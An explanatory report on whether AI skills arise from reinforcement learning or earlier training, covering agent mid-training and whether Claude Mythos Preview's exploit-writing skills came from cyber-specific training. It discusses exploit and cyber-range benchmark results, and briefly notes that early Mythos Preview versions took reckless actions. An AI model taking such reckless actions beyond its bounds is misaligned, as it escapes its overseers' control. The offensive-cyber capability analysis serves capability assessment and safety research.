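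The figure of 35 groups should not be used to forecast what a frontier model will learn, because it comes from tiny models in a puzzle world. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters and the largest had 85 million, hundreds of times fewer than the larger Olmo 3, and their language had 108 words. Lowering the learning rate, or using a simpler optimiser, doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed. The team wanted to repeat the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but that model couldn't play whole games reliably enough. The finding that successes matter more than attempts probably carries over, since it follows from how GRPO works.

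### Adding a few worked solutions

If a model never solves a problem, the developer can train it on a worked solution. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added this step to RL for five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find which problems the model solved easily, rarely or never. A teacher then wrote solutions to 20 problems, 10 that the model solved only after many attempts and 10 that it never solved. They fine-tuned the model on those solutions, then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They went through the whole process three times.

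This training raised average pass@256 on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and on MATH-500 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had left 538 test problems unsolved (counting a problem once for each model that missed it), and this training made 226 of them solvable. Since 350 were still unsolved afterward, the trained models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 problems that the base models could solve.

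The gain didn't come from RL alone, because the model also had sixty worked solutions from an outside source. That is very few compared with normal distillation, but the main comparison doesn't include a version with the solutions and no RL. Cai and colleagues therefore show that a little teaching can make RL much more productive, but not that RL discovered the new methods itself.

The base scores are also suspiciously low. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 17.7% on MATH-500 with one attempt, compared with 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' tests. A DeepSeek model that had already learned from R1's reasoning scored only 15.2%. Some of the improvement may have come from models learning to finish their answers or format them as expected. The results varied by model. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL did better than the curriculum at pass@256 on two of the three benchmarks. For Llama, ordinary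 RL cut pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, while the curriculum raised it to 88.0%.

For hazardous skills, a few expert solutions could get training past the point where ordinary RL stalls. To prevent this, a developer would have to control those solutions as well as the training compute. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a computer can check the answers. Nobody has tested whether 20 solutions per round would also work for a hazardous scientific task.

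### What RL can take away

The fall in pass@256 during RL could mean that the model has forgotten how to solve some problems, or that it no longer tries the right approach. Zhou and Li's *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) separated these explanations using Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A computer can list every correct solution, so they could measure what share a model found.

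When a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was trained using PPO, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.1% at step 50 to 28.5% at step 275, but the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. Given 320 attempts at each problem, it found 33.7% of the correct solutions at step 50 but only 11.1% at step 275. A related model trained in a separate GRPO run narrowed in the same way.

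These falls start from a checkpoint partway through RL. The base model had solved only 22.8% of the problems within 256 attempts, mainly because it rarely wrote its answers in a valid format. The final model was therefore still better than the base model on this measure, even though it had lost much of the variety it showed early in training.

Most of the loss happened at the first arithmetic operation. When Zhou and Li gave the final model only the opening of a particular solution, such as "4 ×", it completed a solution of that type 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the opening. They also found 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. Given those openings, the final model completed the solution 52.9% of the time, slightly more often than at step 50, so it could still carry out methods that it no longer started on its own.

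A tester could see an RL-trained model fail hundreds of times and miss an ability that returns when a user suggests how to begin. Someone with access to the weights can also recover some of the lost ability. Zhou and Li mixed part of the final model with the weights from step 50, which raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without reducing accuracy on single attempts.

RL doesn't always cause this narrowing. Zhou and Li also measured the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on six mathematics benchmarks after each stage of post-training. Between the end of SFT and the end of RL, average pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%. Olmo 3 went through SFT and preference training before RL, whereas many of the models that narrowed went straight from pretraining to RL. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the earlier stages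 prevented narrowing.

### What "beyond the base model" can mean

A language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so a base model could in principle produce any solution that fits within its length limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce the right reasoning, given an astronomical number of attempts. The claim that RL cannot take a model beyond its base is therefore informative only if it includes a limit on the number of attempts.

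If a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the whole solution once in 10 billion attempts. No practical test would detect the ability, and RL that rewarded only complete solutions would almost never have a success to reinforce. But if the developer rewards each correct step, or starts with shorter problems, the model succeeds often enough to learn. If RL raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model completes the solution 35% of the time. For anyone using the model, the ability would be new, even though RL had technically only made existing behaviour more likely.

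RL may have produced the gains in the Manufactoria and word-problem experiments by assembling a rare whole from more common parts. This explanation also fits the evidence that RL can combine skills a model already has. RL helped much less where the parts were missing, as when the word-problem models had seen almost none of the second story in pretraining.

Developers can't rule out a capability in the final model because the base model failed 128 times. In the puzzle world, RL could learn from a success rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, testing 100 similar tasks with 128 attempts each would produce about 13 successes, and a tester would be very unlikely to see none. Recording partial progress would help with long tasks, where complete successes may be far rarer. A short RL run on the tasks would test more directly what further training could do, although the sudden rise in the Manufactoria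 experiment shows that a run can end before performance improves.

RL also needs a way to score attempts. A computer can often check whether a software exploit works and give partial credit for incomplete attempts. It can't easily check whether a laboratory procedure would work, and a language model used as a judge may reward answers that merely sound right. RL is therefore more likely to turn rare successes into a dependable skill in cybersecurity than in laboratory biology, unless developers find a reliable way to score laboratory work.

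## Do autonomous agent skills come from reinforcement learning or from earlier stages?

To act autonomously for a long time, a model needs several skills, which it may learn at different stages of training. An agent fixing a bug, for example, must call its tools in exactly the right format and interpret what they return, such as error messages. It must also plan what to look at next, notice when a change has made things worse, and keep going until the job is finished. A program called a scaffold, or harness, runs the model's commands and feeds the output back to it.

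At step *t*, the model chooses action aₜ with probability

π(aₜ | q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where q is the task and each o is the output that followed an action. Early mistakes stay in this record and can affect every later choice. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e and repairs a share c of its mistakes. Its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. If it repairs half of its mistakes, that chance rises to 61%, and if it repairs 90% of them, to 90%. Learning to repair 90% of its mistakes therefore helps the agent as much as lowering its error rate to 0.1%.

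APTBench, a test for base models, measures some of these skills separately. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a small model from the Chinese company Tencent, describes the test's coding questions, in which a model must pick the right plan, write the next terminal command or diagnose an error. In other questions, the model must choose a tool and fill in the parameters. No question requires it to complete a whole task, so the test doesn't measure persistence.

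### Agent records and RL environments

Pretraining text includes much of the material an agent works with, such as code, manuals and error messages, but it rarely shows somebody using them together. A pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project, records the lines that a developer changed. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of agent-style mid-training, points out that pull requests don't record how the developer found those lines or how failed tests led to revisions. Length is another obstacle. Singhal and colleagues note that whole repositories and build logs can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, far longer than the sequences used in pretraining.

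An RL environment lets a model practise a task using a set of tools, a sandbox and an automatic check. For a software task, the sandbox is an isolated copy of a project as it stood before somebody fixed a known bug. The model can search and edit files and run commands there, and the project's own tests check the result. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the system that produced ROME, an open agent model. Each task in that system runs in its own sandbox with restricted network access, so a crash or a deleted file doesn't affect other tasks.

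The attempts take a lot of compute. For each update to Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues ran 64 attempts at each of 16 problems, with up to 200 turns and 256,000 tokens per attempt. Each attempt gets a single score at the end that covers all its turns, even though some of the actions in a successful attempt may have been useless. ROME's developers gave credit to groups of related actions instead of individual tokens, and report that this made training on long tasks more stable.

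Runnable environments are also scarce. *daVinci-Dev* used the text of about 6 million Python pull requests for training, but SWE-rebench, a public collection of runnable tasks made from such requests, had only 21,336 tasks. This scarcity is one reason developers have tried to teach agent skills from written records during mid-training.

### Mid-training on software work

*daVinci-Dev* started from two Qwen2.5 base models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and used two kinds of mid-training data. The first was 68.6 billion tokens of rebuilt pull requests. Each document gave the reported problem, then the relevant files, then the developer's edits. Another Qwen model added a summary and clearer descriptions of the edits. The second was 3.1 billion tokens of real agent sessions, in which GLM-4.6 worked on runnable projects. About 18,500 of these sessions passed the tests and 55,500 failed.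 The team kept the failures because they show an agent responding to errors.

The researchers then took versions with and without mid-training and fine-tuned them on the same agent sessions. One set was a public collection of 0.11 billion tokens, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was the 0.7 billion tokens of successful GLM-4.6 sessions. The table shows the share of problems each version solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

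| Fine-tuning data | Mid-training data | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sessions | None | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| Public sessions | Pull requests | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| GLM-4.6 sessions | None | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| GLM-4.6 sessions | Pull requests | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.6 sessions | Pull requests and agent sessions | 56.1% | 58.5% |

Mid-training on 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests added 8.4 points to the larger model when the fine-tuning data was weak, but only 1.6 when it was strong. Without any mid-training, replacing the weak fine-tuning data with the strong data, which contained less than a billion tokens of demonstrations, added about 18 points to either model.

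Mid-training could also produce a working agent without any later fine-tuning. After mid-training on agent sessions alone, the larger model solved 47.1% of the problems. Adding the Python pull requests raised this to 54.8%, close to what strong fine-tuning achieved by itself. But the successful sessions in this mid-training mixture, each repeated three times, were the same ones the team used for fine-tuning. The result shows that next-token training on recorded sessions works whether the developer does it during mid-training or fine-tuning. It also means a base model may already be a capable agent.

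### Three further comparisons

Tencent trained Youtu-LLM, a model with only 2 billion parameters, from scratch. The last stage before post-training used 340 billion tokens, about 60% of them from agent records covering mathematics, code, research and tool use. The model's APTBench score rose by a little over 6 points during this stage. Each doubling of the number of tokens added roughly the same amount, so much of the gain came in the first 34 billion tokens.

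The team also put versions with and without agent mid-training through the same SFT and RL. On SWE-bench Verified, the version with this stage solved 33.4% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 26.2% for the other, so the gain was not limited to more reliable first attempts. The version without the stage seems to have received neither its 340 billion tokens of training nor the final drop in learning rate, so some of the difference may come from extra training of any kind.

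Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, tested research agents, which search the web and combine what they find. They made AgentFounder by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 300 billion tokens. For one kind of training data, a language model wrote a plan and the first tool call for a question, but the team didn't run the tool. For the other, the team took old agent sessions, added alternative actions at each step, and marked which action the agent had chosen and whether the agent eventually succeeded.

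With three fine-tuning sets, AgentFounder beat the original Qwen model by an average of about 6 points on four tests. The improvement on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, ranged from 4.5 to 14.3 points depending on the fine-tuning set. In a separate test of data volume, the average chance of success within three attempts rose from 54.2% to 62.2% over 315 billion tokens. Nearly half of the gain came in the first 15 billion tokens, similar to the pattern for Youtu-LLM.

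In smaller runs of 50 billion tokens, Su and colleagues found that training only on the plans and first tool calls raised the score on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, from 67.0% to 72.8%. Replacing some of this data with the reworked sessions didn't consistently improve the results, so much of the benefit came from examples of how to begin a task. Persistence may need longer records, though. A second stage that let the model read full sessions of up to 128,000 tokens raised the BrowseComp score from 31.4% to 35.5%.

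Singhal and colleagues' recipe from October 2026 provides the largest of the four comparisons. They applied it to two NVIDIA models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30 billion parameters) and Nemotron 3.5 Super (120 billion). They then used the same 100 billion tokens, mostly agent sessions, to fine-tune versions with and without mid-training. The next table shows some of their results alongside those for Youtu-LLM and AgentFounder. In each row, both versions had the same post-training.

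| Model | Added tokens | Test | Without mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youtu-LLM | 340 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Youtu-LLM | 340 billion | BFCL V3 (tool calls) | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| AgentFounder | About 300 billion | BrowseComp | 28.6% | 39.9% |
| AgentFounder | About 300 billion | GAIA | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 500 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 60.7% | 64.5% |
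| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 500 billion | SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 280 billion | DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 280 billion | SWE-bench Pro | 53.9% | 51.8% |

Mid-training improved six of the eight scores, but only one by more than 10 points, and the larger models were already capable agents without it. Singhal and colleagues ran each comparison once and warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. They also didn't test whether 500 billion more tokens of ordinary pretraining or fine-tuning would have raised the scores as much.

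Lightning's improvement from mid-training came mostly from agent sessions. After 100 billion tokens of mid-training on natural software data, with no agent sessions, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 59.7% to 60.5%. With agent sessions in the mixture, it reached 63.5%. The small gain from natural data is consistent with *daVinci-Dev*, which found that pull requests added little once the fine-tuning was strong.

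Models did learn at least one useful component skill from natural data. An agent that edits a file repeatedly has to remember what the file now contains. Singhal and colleagues gave base models the full history of a file and asked them to reproduce its final state. After 10 billion tokens of mid-training without records of code changes, the model got 1.3% of files exactly right, compared with 29.8% when those records made up half the training mixture.

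The agent sessions mainly helped models cope with different scaffolds. The 3.8-point gain on SWE-bench Verified was measured with OpenHands, a scaffold on which Lightning already did well. Across six scaffolds, the average rose from 48.1% to 59.8%, and on OpenAI's Codex scaffold the score rose from 42.1% to 61.1%. The problems were the same each time, so much of the difference was probably skill with particular tools and formats. Testing a model on only one unfamiliar scaffold could therefore seriously underestimate what it can do.

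Training a model to predict its tools' outputs made it a worse agent. In an earlier version of the training recipe, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 37.8% to 27.5% when tool outputs counted towards the loss. When they didn't count, the model could still read them, and it learned which action came next. Singhal and colleagues suggest that predicting long, noisy logs used up capacity the model needed for learning to act.

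### What reinforcement learning adds

We have good theoretical reasons to expect RL to improve recovery and persistence. A model that imitates recorded sessions learns from situations that another agent got into, so its own mistakes may lead it to situations that those sessions didn't cover. In RL, the model has to deal with its own mistakes, and its reward depends on finishing the task.

The most direct measurements are less impressive, partly because the training was short or indirect. Yang and colleagues trained one checkpoint to repair code without an agent scaffold. The model received a problem and some files that were probably relevant, then wrote a repair. Most problems had no runnable environment, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judged the answers. Training usually took 40 to 50 steps.

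On SWE-bench Verified, the model's score without an agent scaffold rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. In OpenHands, where it had to find the files and run commands itself, its score rose from 49.8% to 50.8%, and its success rate within four attempts rose from 64.2% to 65.0%. Yang and colleagues conclude that better code repair carries over to agent work. This is plausible because an agent still has to write a correct repair, but a one-point gain is about the size of the run-to-run variation that Singhal and colleagues report for Super on this benchmark.

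*daVinci-Dev* includes a similar comparison for Kimi-Dev, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With the same mid-training and fine-tuning, Kimi-Dev scored about 46.0% without RL (estimated from a chart) and 48.6% with it on scaffold-free software tasks. *daVinci-Dev* also reports that, after fine-tuning on the GLM-4.6 sessions, the released Kimi-Dev scored no higher than the plain Qwen base model (56.2% versus 56.6%), which had neither Kimi-Dev's 150 billion tokens of mid-training nor its RL.

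Singhal and colleagues applied RL directly to tool use, software and other tasks that a program could check. They trained Lightning for 20 steps across 14 environments, starting from fine-tuned versions with and without mid-training. The mid-trained version went from 63.2% to 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the other from 61.2% to 60.4%. The team considers 20 steps too short to measure what RL can add, and says that clear gains were hard to get after strong fine-tuning in a model of this size. The results show only that the advantage from mid-training remained after 20 steps of RL.

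The choice of problems also limited that experiment. Singhal and colleagues kept only problems that both versions solved in some attempts and failed in others. This made the comparison fair but left out problems that the mid-trained version could sometimes solve but the other never could. Mid-training might help RL most on those problems, by supplying the first successes.

Yang and colleagues also ran RL in full software environments, using OpenHands as the scaffold and test results as the reward. They don't give scores from immediately before and after this stage. The finished model scored 50.2% in OpenHands, about the same as after the code-repair training, so the published figures show no clear gain. Before training, they removed every problem that an intermediate model solved in all of 16 attempts, along with 90% of those it never solved. RL therefore mostly used problems that the model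 could already solve some of the time after earlier training.

A model can become a fairly strong software agent when RL is the only training added for that purpose. The developers of DeepSWE-Preview, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE test, made it by applying RL to an ordinary Qwen3 assistant with 32 billion parameters. *daVinci-Dev* compares published models and lists its score on SWE-bench Verified as 42.2%, against 52.6% and 54.6% for two models that other teams fine-tuned from the same Qwen3 series. The comparison doesn't include the assistant's score before RL, and the models used different scaffolds, so it can't show how much RL contributed or that fine-tuning by imitation is better.

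None of these results comes from a long RL run in full software environments with scores from both before and after the run, so they are weak evidence about how much RL contributes to frontier agents, whose developers can run far more attempts. They do show that a model can reach a high level of agent skill before any RL of its own.

### Skills that began in another model's RL

A model's skill may have first arisen in another model's training. GLM-4.6, which generated the sessions for *daVinci-Dev*, had almost certainly already been trained with RL. Su and colleagues reused sessions discarded from earlier post-training, and some of their source text came from web searches that agents had made during RL. Singhal and colleagues collected sessions from several teacher models across more than ten scaffolds. In each case, mid-training may have passed on habits that RL had produced in other models,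 which makes it partly a form of distillation.

The pull-request data in *daVinci-Dev* is the best evidence against explaining everything this way. People wrote the original code changes, and the data contained no agent sessions, yet mid-training on it improved results for all four combinations of model size and fine-tuning data. But another language model had rewritten the descriptions, and every version then learned to act as an agent through fine-tuning on sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GLM-4.6. The experiment shows that human records can prepare a model to learn agent skills, but not that a model could learn the whole skill from them.

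To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need agent sessions from a teacher model that was trained neither with RL nor on the outputs of RL-trained models. Such a teacher might succeed too rarely to produce many useful sessions, in which case RL could be essential for discovering a skill even though later models can learn it by imitation. A developer who wanted to keep a model from becoming an autonomous agent, or from gaining the offensive cyber skills that depend on acting autonomously, would have to keep agent sessions out of the earlier training stages as well as skip RL.

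### Can mid-training leave less for RL to add?

Agent mid-training may reduce what a model later gains from RL. Singhal and colleagues cite findings that very long SFT can have this effect, and they report seeing it in their own training. They reason that mid-training mostly on agent sessions would amount to a much longer SFT stage, so they limited sessions to 10–15% of the mixture. But they didn't train a version with a much higher share and then apply RL, so their warning is an inference from SFT results.

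A model can gain less from RL and still end up better. Suppose mid-training raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and RL then raises it to 62%. RL has added only 7 points, but the model still scores higher than it would have if RL alone had taken it from 40% to 60%. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's small models, RL similarly added less when pretraining had already covered more of the hard problems. The more serious possibility is that long imitation makes a model worse at learning from rewards, so that it finishes below a model with less preparation. This could happen, for example, if the model's attempts at a problem become so alike that they nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, leaving RL with little to compare.

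The available scores show no sign of that narrowing at moderate doses. After 500 billion tokens of Singhal and colleagues' mid-training, Lightning's success within three attempts on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72.2% to 75.0% after fine-tuning. Agent records made up a much higher share of Youtu-LLM's last mid-training stage, about 60%, and the model still scored higher on five of six agent tests after SFT and RL. But its RL covered mathematics, programming, instructions and safety, so these results don't show whether the model could still improve through practice as an agent.

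## Did Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills come from general or cyber-specific training?

None of those experiments measured whether a better software agent also becomes a better attacker. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The company offered it only to selected partners, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing, largely because of its cyber skills. Several outside groups have measured those skills, but the public knows little about the training that produced them.

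In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, then write exploits (code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't). "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," they write, attributing them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

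The word "explicitly" could mean that the training included no security tasks, or that it included some but Anthropic wasn't aiming for exploits. A model trained to repair security flaws, for example, would also learn what they look like. The news summary *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* made the stronger claim that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the training data only as public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" afterward but doesn't list the tasks used in RL.

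### The case for cyber-specific training

Soon after the announcement, an outside researcher suggested that Mythos Preview's cyber skills came mostly from RL on cyberattacks. The researcher called this highly speculative and had no inside information, but gave several reasons.

Attacks suit RL because it is much easier to check whether one worked than to create it. Carlini and colleagues describe a standard tool that reliably distinguishes real memory errors from imagined ones. When they used it with an earlier Claude model, all 112 bugs they reported to Firefox's developers were real. AI developers also have a huge supply of open-source software to train models on, and they already run sandboxes for ordinary software tasks. Anthropic could have turned the cyber tests from its safety evaluations into training environments. A model that is already a good programmer would succeed often enough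 early in training for RL to reinforce its successes.

These reasons show that such training would have been practical, and others were already doing similar training. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* dates from 2025, and SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities. But the reasons apply to any large developer, so they don't show what Anthropic did.

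The researcher's other argument is based on Mythos Preview's own gains, which seemed to be very large in cyber, substantial in coding and smaller in most other areas. More pretraining usually improves a model modestly across many areas, while a sharp rise in one area usually comes from training aimed at it.

The two accounts could both be true. Anthropic described the purpose of the training, not which stage produced the skills. Developers use RL to improve coding, reasoning and autonomy as well as cyber skills. If RL on ordinary software tasks produced most of the cyber skill, the skill would be a by-product, as Anthropic says, and would also have come from RL, as the outside researcher says.

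### How concentrated was the gain?

The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. The exploit scores in the third and fourth rows come from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the mathematics scores from the security company Adaptive Security, and the rest from Anthropic.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
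|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw from a description | 67% (later revised to 74%) | 83% |
| Firefox 147: write a working exploit | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 attempts |
| ExploitGym: exploit the intended flaw within two hours | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench: gain full control of a browser's JavaScript engine | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| USAMO 2026, a mathematics competition | 42.3% | 97.6% |

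The largest cyber gains were in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 was already fairly good at the simpler task of reproducing a known flaw. ExploitBench awards credit for 16 separate abilities on the way to full control. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested could at least trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the engine's security sandbox.

A sharp rise like this can come from a broader improvement, because gains per step compound over the many steps of an exploit. If an exploit takes 20 equally hard steps, raising the success rate per step from 79% to 98% raises the completion rate from about 1% to about 67%. That is a large improvement per step, but a model could gain that much on general coding tests without any training on exploits.

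The Firefox result is also narrow. It shows that Mythos Preview could use a few bugs very reliably, but it shows much less about how many kinds of flaw the model could exploit. Anthropic describes the test as 250 trials, so 181 successes would be a rate of 72%, but almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models, and it used four different bugs in all.

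The USAMO score counts against the claim that the gains were mostly in cyber and coding, since a 55-point rise in competition mathematics is as striking as most of the cyber results. But it doesn't rule out targeted training. Answers in mathematics are easy to check, so developers can use RL there too, and Anthropic could have trained the model heavily on several subjects at once.

Anthropic's index of general capability supports the company's account somewhat better. The index combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one score per model. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic calculated

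slope ratio = recent rate of improvement ÷ earlier rate of improvement.

With Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the recent period began. General capability therefore seems to have risen faster than before, but the uncertainty is large because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well. The result also depends on which benchmarks are used. If the gains were mostly in coding, a set with many coding benchmarks would show a faster rise.

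Anthropic attributes the gains it could explain to advances by its human researchers. Those could include an advance in general RL methods, a better pretraining recipe or a new set of security environments. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail but withheld it from the public.

Some of the skill clearly depended on pretraining. When Carlini and colleagues asked the model to exploit known flaws in the Linux operating system, it sometimes referred to published explanations of how to do so, which is partly why they preferred to test it on undiscovered flaws. On ExploitBench, the model carried out a plan that a benchmark author had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex, and there was no public account of the technique to copy. That suggests more than recall, but either practice on exploits or strong general programming skill could explain it.

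### Ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the broadest public comparison with other models. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

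Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models was mostly in exploit development. Organisations in Project Glasswing reported far more vulnerabilities after they got the model, but the programme also provided up to $100 million in credits, so they may have searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

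A 7-month lead is unusual, but many changes could have caused it. If the model was equally far ahead in general ability, its cyber lead would need no cyber-specific explanation. Anthropic's general index can't show whether it was, because it uses different benchmarks and gives a ratio of slopes instead of a lead in months.

### Two checkpoints of the same model

Epoch also scored an earlier internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview and found it close to GPT-5.5. Some of the public argument about whether the model was exceptional arose because people were comparing different versions.

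The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack step by step. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial system. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed "Cooling Tower". *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

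With so few attempts, chance could explain part of the difference. If two checkpoints were equally capable and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. Epoch's results on a larger set of benchmarks make it more likely that the improvement is real. The ranges also have no active defenders, so neither result shows how the model would do against a well-protected network.

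If the improvement is real, late training mattered. No source describes the training between the checkpoints. It may have included RL on cyberattacks, but more RL on ordinary software or long agent tasks could also have improved performance on the ranges. Even a small gain in reliability would be enough to produce the improvement. If all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were equally hard and the model couldn't recover from a failure, raising its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double its completion rate from 30% to 60%.

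Late training can also change how a model behaves during a test. Anthropic reports that some early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions, and that some of its most effective training against such actions came after those versions. So Anthropic changed the model's behaviour late in development, though it doesn't link this change to AISI's results. A model that became more persistent, or better at managing a long record of its own actions, could complete more of an attack without knowing more about security.

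Equal scores at the two checkpoints wouldn't have settled the dispute either, because Anthropic could have finished any cyber training before it saved the first one. To use checkpoints as evidence, outsiders would need to know what the model was trained on between the two, and how its scores on mathematics, coding and other general tests changed over the same period.

### Training open models on security exercises

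In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open-weight models on 164,269 records of agents doing security and coding tasks. They kept only the records that they had run and confirmed to work. They say this method let a team of seven produce open models with leading cyber skills.

That claim makes the outside researcher's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of security training, because the records also included ordinary coding. The method was supervised fine-tuning, so the result isn't evidence about RL. The researcher also predicted that open models would probably match Mythos Preview's cyber skills within a year, because others could recreate such training fairly easily. Li and colleagues' team was small, which fits that reasoning but doesn't show that their models are as capable as Mythos Preview.

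Two earlier studies used designs better suited to the question. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on 486 records of successful attempts at 274 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. It then tested them on three other benchmarks to check whether the skill transfers beyond the training exercises. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) gave security training to three families of models, one of which already had extra training in software engineering. Comparing that family with the others, before and after the security training, can help show how much general software skill contributes and how much the security training adds. The same design could be used on a much stronger model.

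### What later Claude models add

Anthropic has been somewhat more specific about later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, states that the company did not optimise the model for cyber tasks and that any skill at them "likely emerges from its general capabilities". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, similarly describes that model as general-purpose and "not specifically trained for cyber tasks".

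Opus 5 matched or beat Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on many general evaluations. It was also better than its own predecessor at finding software flaws, but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. If general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy were enough to make a model excellent at exploits, we would expect Opus 5 to come closer to Mythos 5. This is the best public evidence that the Mythos models have something more than general ability, and cyber-specific training is an obvious candidate.

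The gap could have other explanations. The Mythos models may be larger, or the general benchmarks may be too easy to show how far ahead they are. The tests in the Opus 5 card leave the model's safeguards on by default, and if the exploit tests did too, refusals could account for some of the gap. Mythos 5 is also a different model from Mythos Preview, so even a full account of its training wouldn't establish what Anthropic did in April.

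Anthropic may also have held back the cyber skills of its other models. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" these capabilities while training Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a summary of the system card by the commentator thezvi, says the model was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in cyber, as we would expect if the attempt had worked. If Anthropic did something similar with Opus 5, we could infer little from that model's weakness at exploits about how Mythos 5 became good at them.

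The gap has continued in later models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in its system card.

### What would settle the question

The simplest useful thing Anthropic could disclose is whether Mythos Preview's RL included tasks that rewarded finding or exploiting security flaws. If neither the RL nor the earlier fine-tuning included such tasks, the outside researcher's explanation would be wrong. If the RL did include them, we would need to know how many there were, what share of the RL compute they used and whether Anthropic had adapted them from its own safety tests. The synthetic data also matters, because it could include records of security work from another model even if Mythos Preview never practised such work itself.

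Some developers already disclose a little of this. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes excluding exploit collections, malware source code and similar material from the training data. Its testers rated the model as competent but clearly limited at carrying out attacks autonomously.

Only an ablation, in which the developer removes one part of the training and repeats the rest, could measure how much the security tasks contributed. Anthropic could start from the checkpoint saved before RL and train two copies with the same amount of compute. One would get the original tasks, and the other would get ordinary software tasks in place of any security tasks. If B is the exploit score before RL, F the score after the original RL and G the score after the version without security tasks, then

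share of the RL gain that depends on security tasks = (F − G) / (F − B).

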